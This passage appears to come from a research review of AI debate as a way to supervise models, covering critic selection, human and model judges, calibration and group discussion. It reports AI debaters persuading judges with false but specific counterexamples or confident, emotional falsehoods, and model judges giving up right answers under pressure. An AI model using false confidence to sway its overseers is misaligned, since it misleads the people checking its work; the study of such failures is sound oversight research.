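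A later analysis posted with the results suggests that extra critiques helped through averaging rather than through harsher opposition. Averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques improved accuracy considerably, while picking the critique harshest on the proposer usually added little. A single critique may miss the flaw or misjudge the solution, and averaging reduces the effect of these errors.

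Critic selection did help on some questions. For five of ten programming problems, the more persuasive critics were better at finding an input on which the program failed. One problem asked for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a branching network. One critic tried small cases, found no failure and still insisted that the proposed formula was wrong, and the judge gave the formula a 59% chance of being right. When a critic gave a specific counterexample, the judge's estimate fell to zero.

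However, the critic's counterexample contained a mistake. It concerned three points in a row, starting from the middle one. The critic claimed that the right answer was 4 moves and that the formula gave 6. The first move always reaches an end, and the second returns to the middle. If m is the average number of moves still needed from there, then

m = 1 + ½ × (1 + m)

because half of the time the next move reaches the wrong end and the walk has to come back. This gives m = 3, so the total is 5. The formula was indeed wrong, but so was the critic's figure. A specific number seems to have persuaded the judge even though it was false, which is worrying for cases where the solution is correct.

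The study can't rule out a modest benefit from stronger critics. It used only 28 questions, mostly ones that Sonnet 4.6 seldom solved, and the estimates became noisier as the team selected more strongly. The judge had to answer with a single word in the main experiments, although letting it reason first changed little on the programming problems. The debaters had no private reasoning, so critics sometimes listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, and by then the judge was less likely to believe them. Selecting among samples also can't reproduce the effects of reinforcement learning that rewards the same bluff across thousands of problems.

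Arcadia Alignment measured the proposer's accuracy, not the judge's. Proposers can improve even if judges often err, as in the debate training experiments, so the result doesn't show that verdicts became more reliable.

### People who already have an opinion

Early studies with people used questions on which judges had no strong views. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) acknowledges this and says that debate may work differently on political or ideological subjects. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 people judged claims about Covid-19. Half broadly accepted the scientific consensus and half were sceptical of it.

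| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate's advantage was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views and 4.7 points among sceptics, though the smaller difference could be due to chance. Much of the benefit for the mainstream group came from judges keeping right answers. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, with no opponent to contradict the consultant, only 49% of judges kept it.

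Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic, but not by much in absolute terms. The researchers used the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone with 70% accuracy who claimed to be 70% sure every time would score

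0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21

After a debate, judges did slightly worse than someone who reported the same confidence in every verdict. They were still overconfident, especially when they claimed to be more than 80% sure. This matters for aggressive debates because a judge may feel certain in response to a debater's certainty.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, and no text was hidden from the judges. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and changed little after a consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%). The improvement is statistically significant, but the people who read debates started below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages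 imply about 90 judges, too few to show that 57.6% is better than chance.

### Model judges and confident falsehoods

Model judges did not reliably benefit from the same debates. When Carro and colleagues gave them no prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The Covid-19 study had found better results with older models. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about as often as people, and 78.5% of the time when it imitated particular people whose beliefs the debaters knew. Those debaters had web sources to cite and argued about different claims, so the studies don't directly contradict each other.

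Carro and colleagues also had groups of model judges discuss a debate after reading it. In groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. The researchers suggest that this could challenge the 2018 assumption about lies. But this difference was not statistically significant after they adjusted for confidence, and the judges were responding to a majority as well as to its arguments. The pattern also reversed when the groups contained different models.

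The most direct evidence about tone comes from an experiment by Agarwal and Khanna (2025), as described in the review of earlier work in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025). One model calmly gave a true answer to a TruthfulQA question, and another gave a false answer with confidence and emotion. The model judge often chose the false answer and was highly confident in its choice.

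This shows that a model judge can accept a confident falsehood over a true answer, but not that the tone was the reason, because the false answer was always the emotional one. The judge might have chosen a calm version of the same falsehood just as often. The debates also had only one round, so the honest model may have had little opportunity to point out the error.

Models can also adopt false answers without any emotional pressure. Wynn and colleagues had groups of three small models exchange answers and told each model to treat the others' reasoning as advice. On commonsense questions, the accuracy of the majority answer fell after discussion in every group they tried, though in some it fell by less than one point. Models often gave up right answers and seldom challenged bad reasoning. A mild exchange can therefore fail too, because no model is assigned to object.

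### The presence of a critic and its aggressiveness

Most of these experiments compare a debate with no debate, so they measure the effect of having a critic at all, not the effect of forcing it to oppose. Elasky and colleagues let critics agree with the proposer, and the critics helped in three of five pairings. Arcadia Alignment instructed its critics to argue that every solution was wrong and forbade them to hedge or concede, and they usually helped too. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, so comparing them can't show which instruction works better.

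None of the experiments described in this section changed only a critic's aggressiveness while keeping its objections the same. Both Khan and colleagues and Arcadia Alignment varied how persuasive a critic was, but selecting arguments for persuasiveness can change their content as much as their manner. The critique that lowered the judge's estimate to zero and the weaker one both emphatically called the formula wrong, and they differed mainly in that the first had a counterexample.

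The rewriting test described earlier could do that, and Elasky and colleagues' results suggest running it on two kinds of judge. Hostility should have little effect on a judge that works through the problem and more on one that summarises what the critic wrote. If it affected both equally, checking the critic's claims would protect less against an aggressive debater than those results imply.
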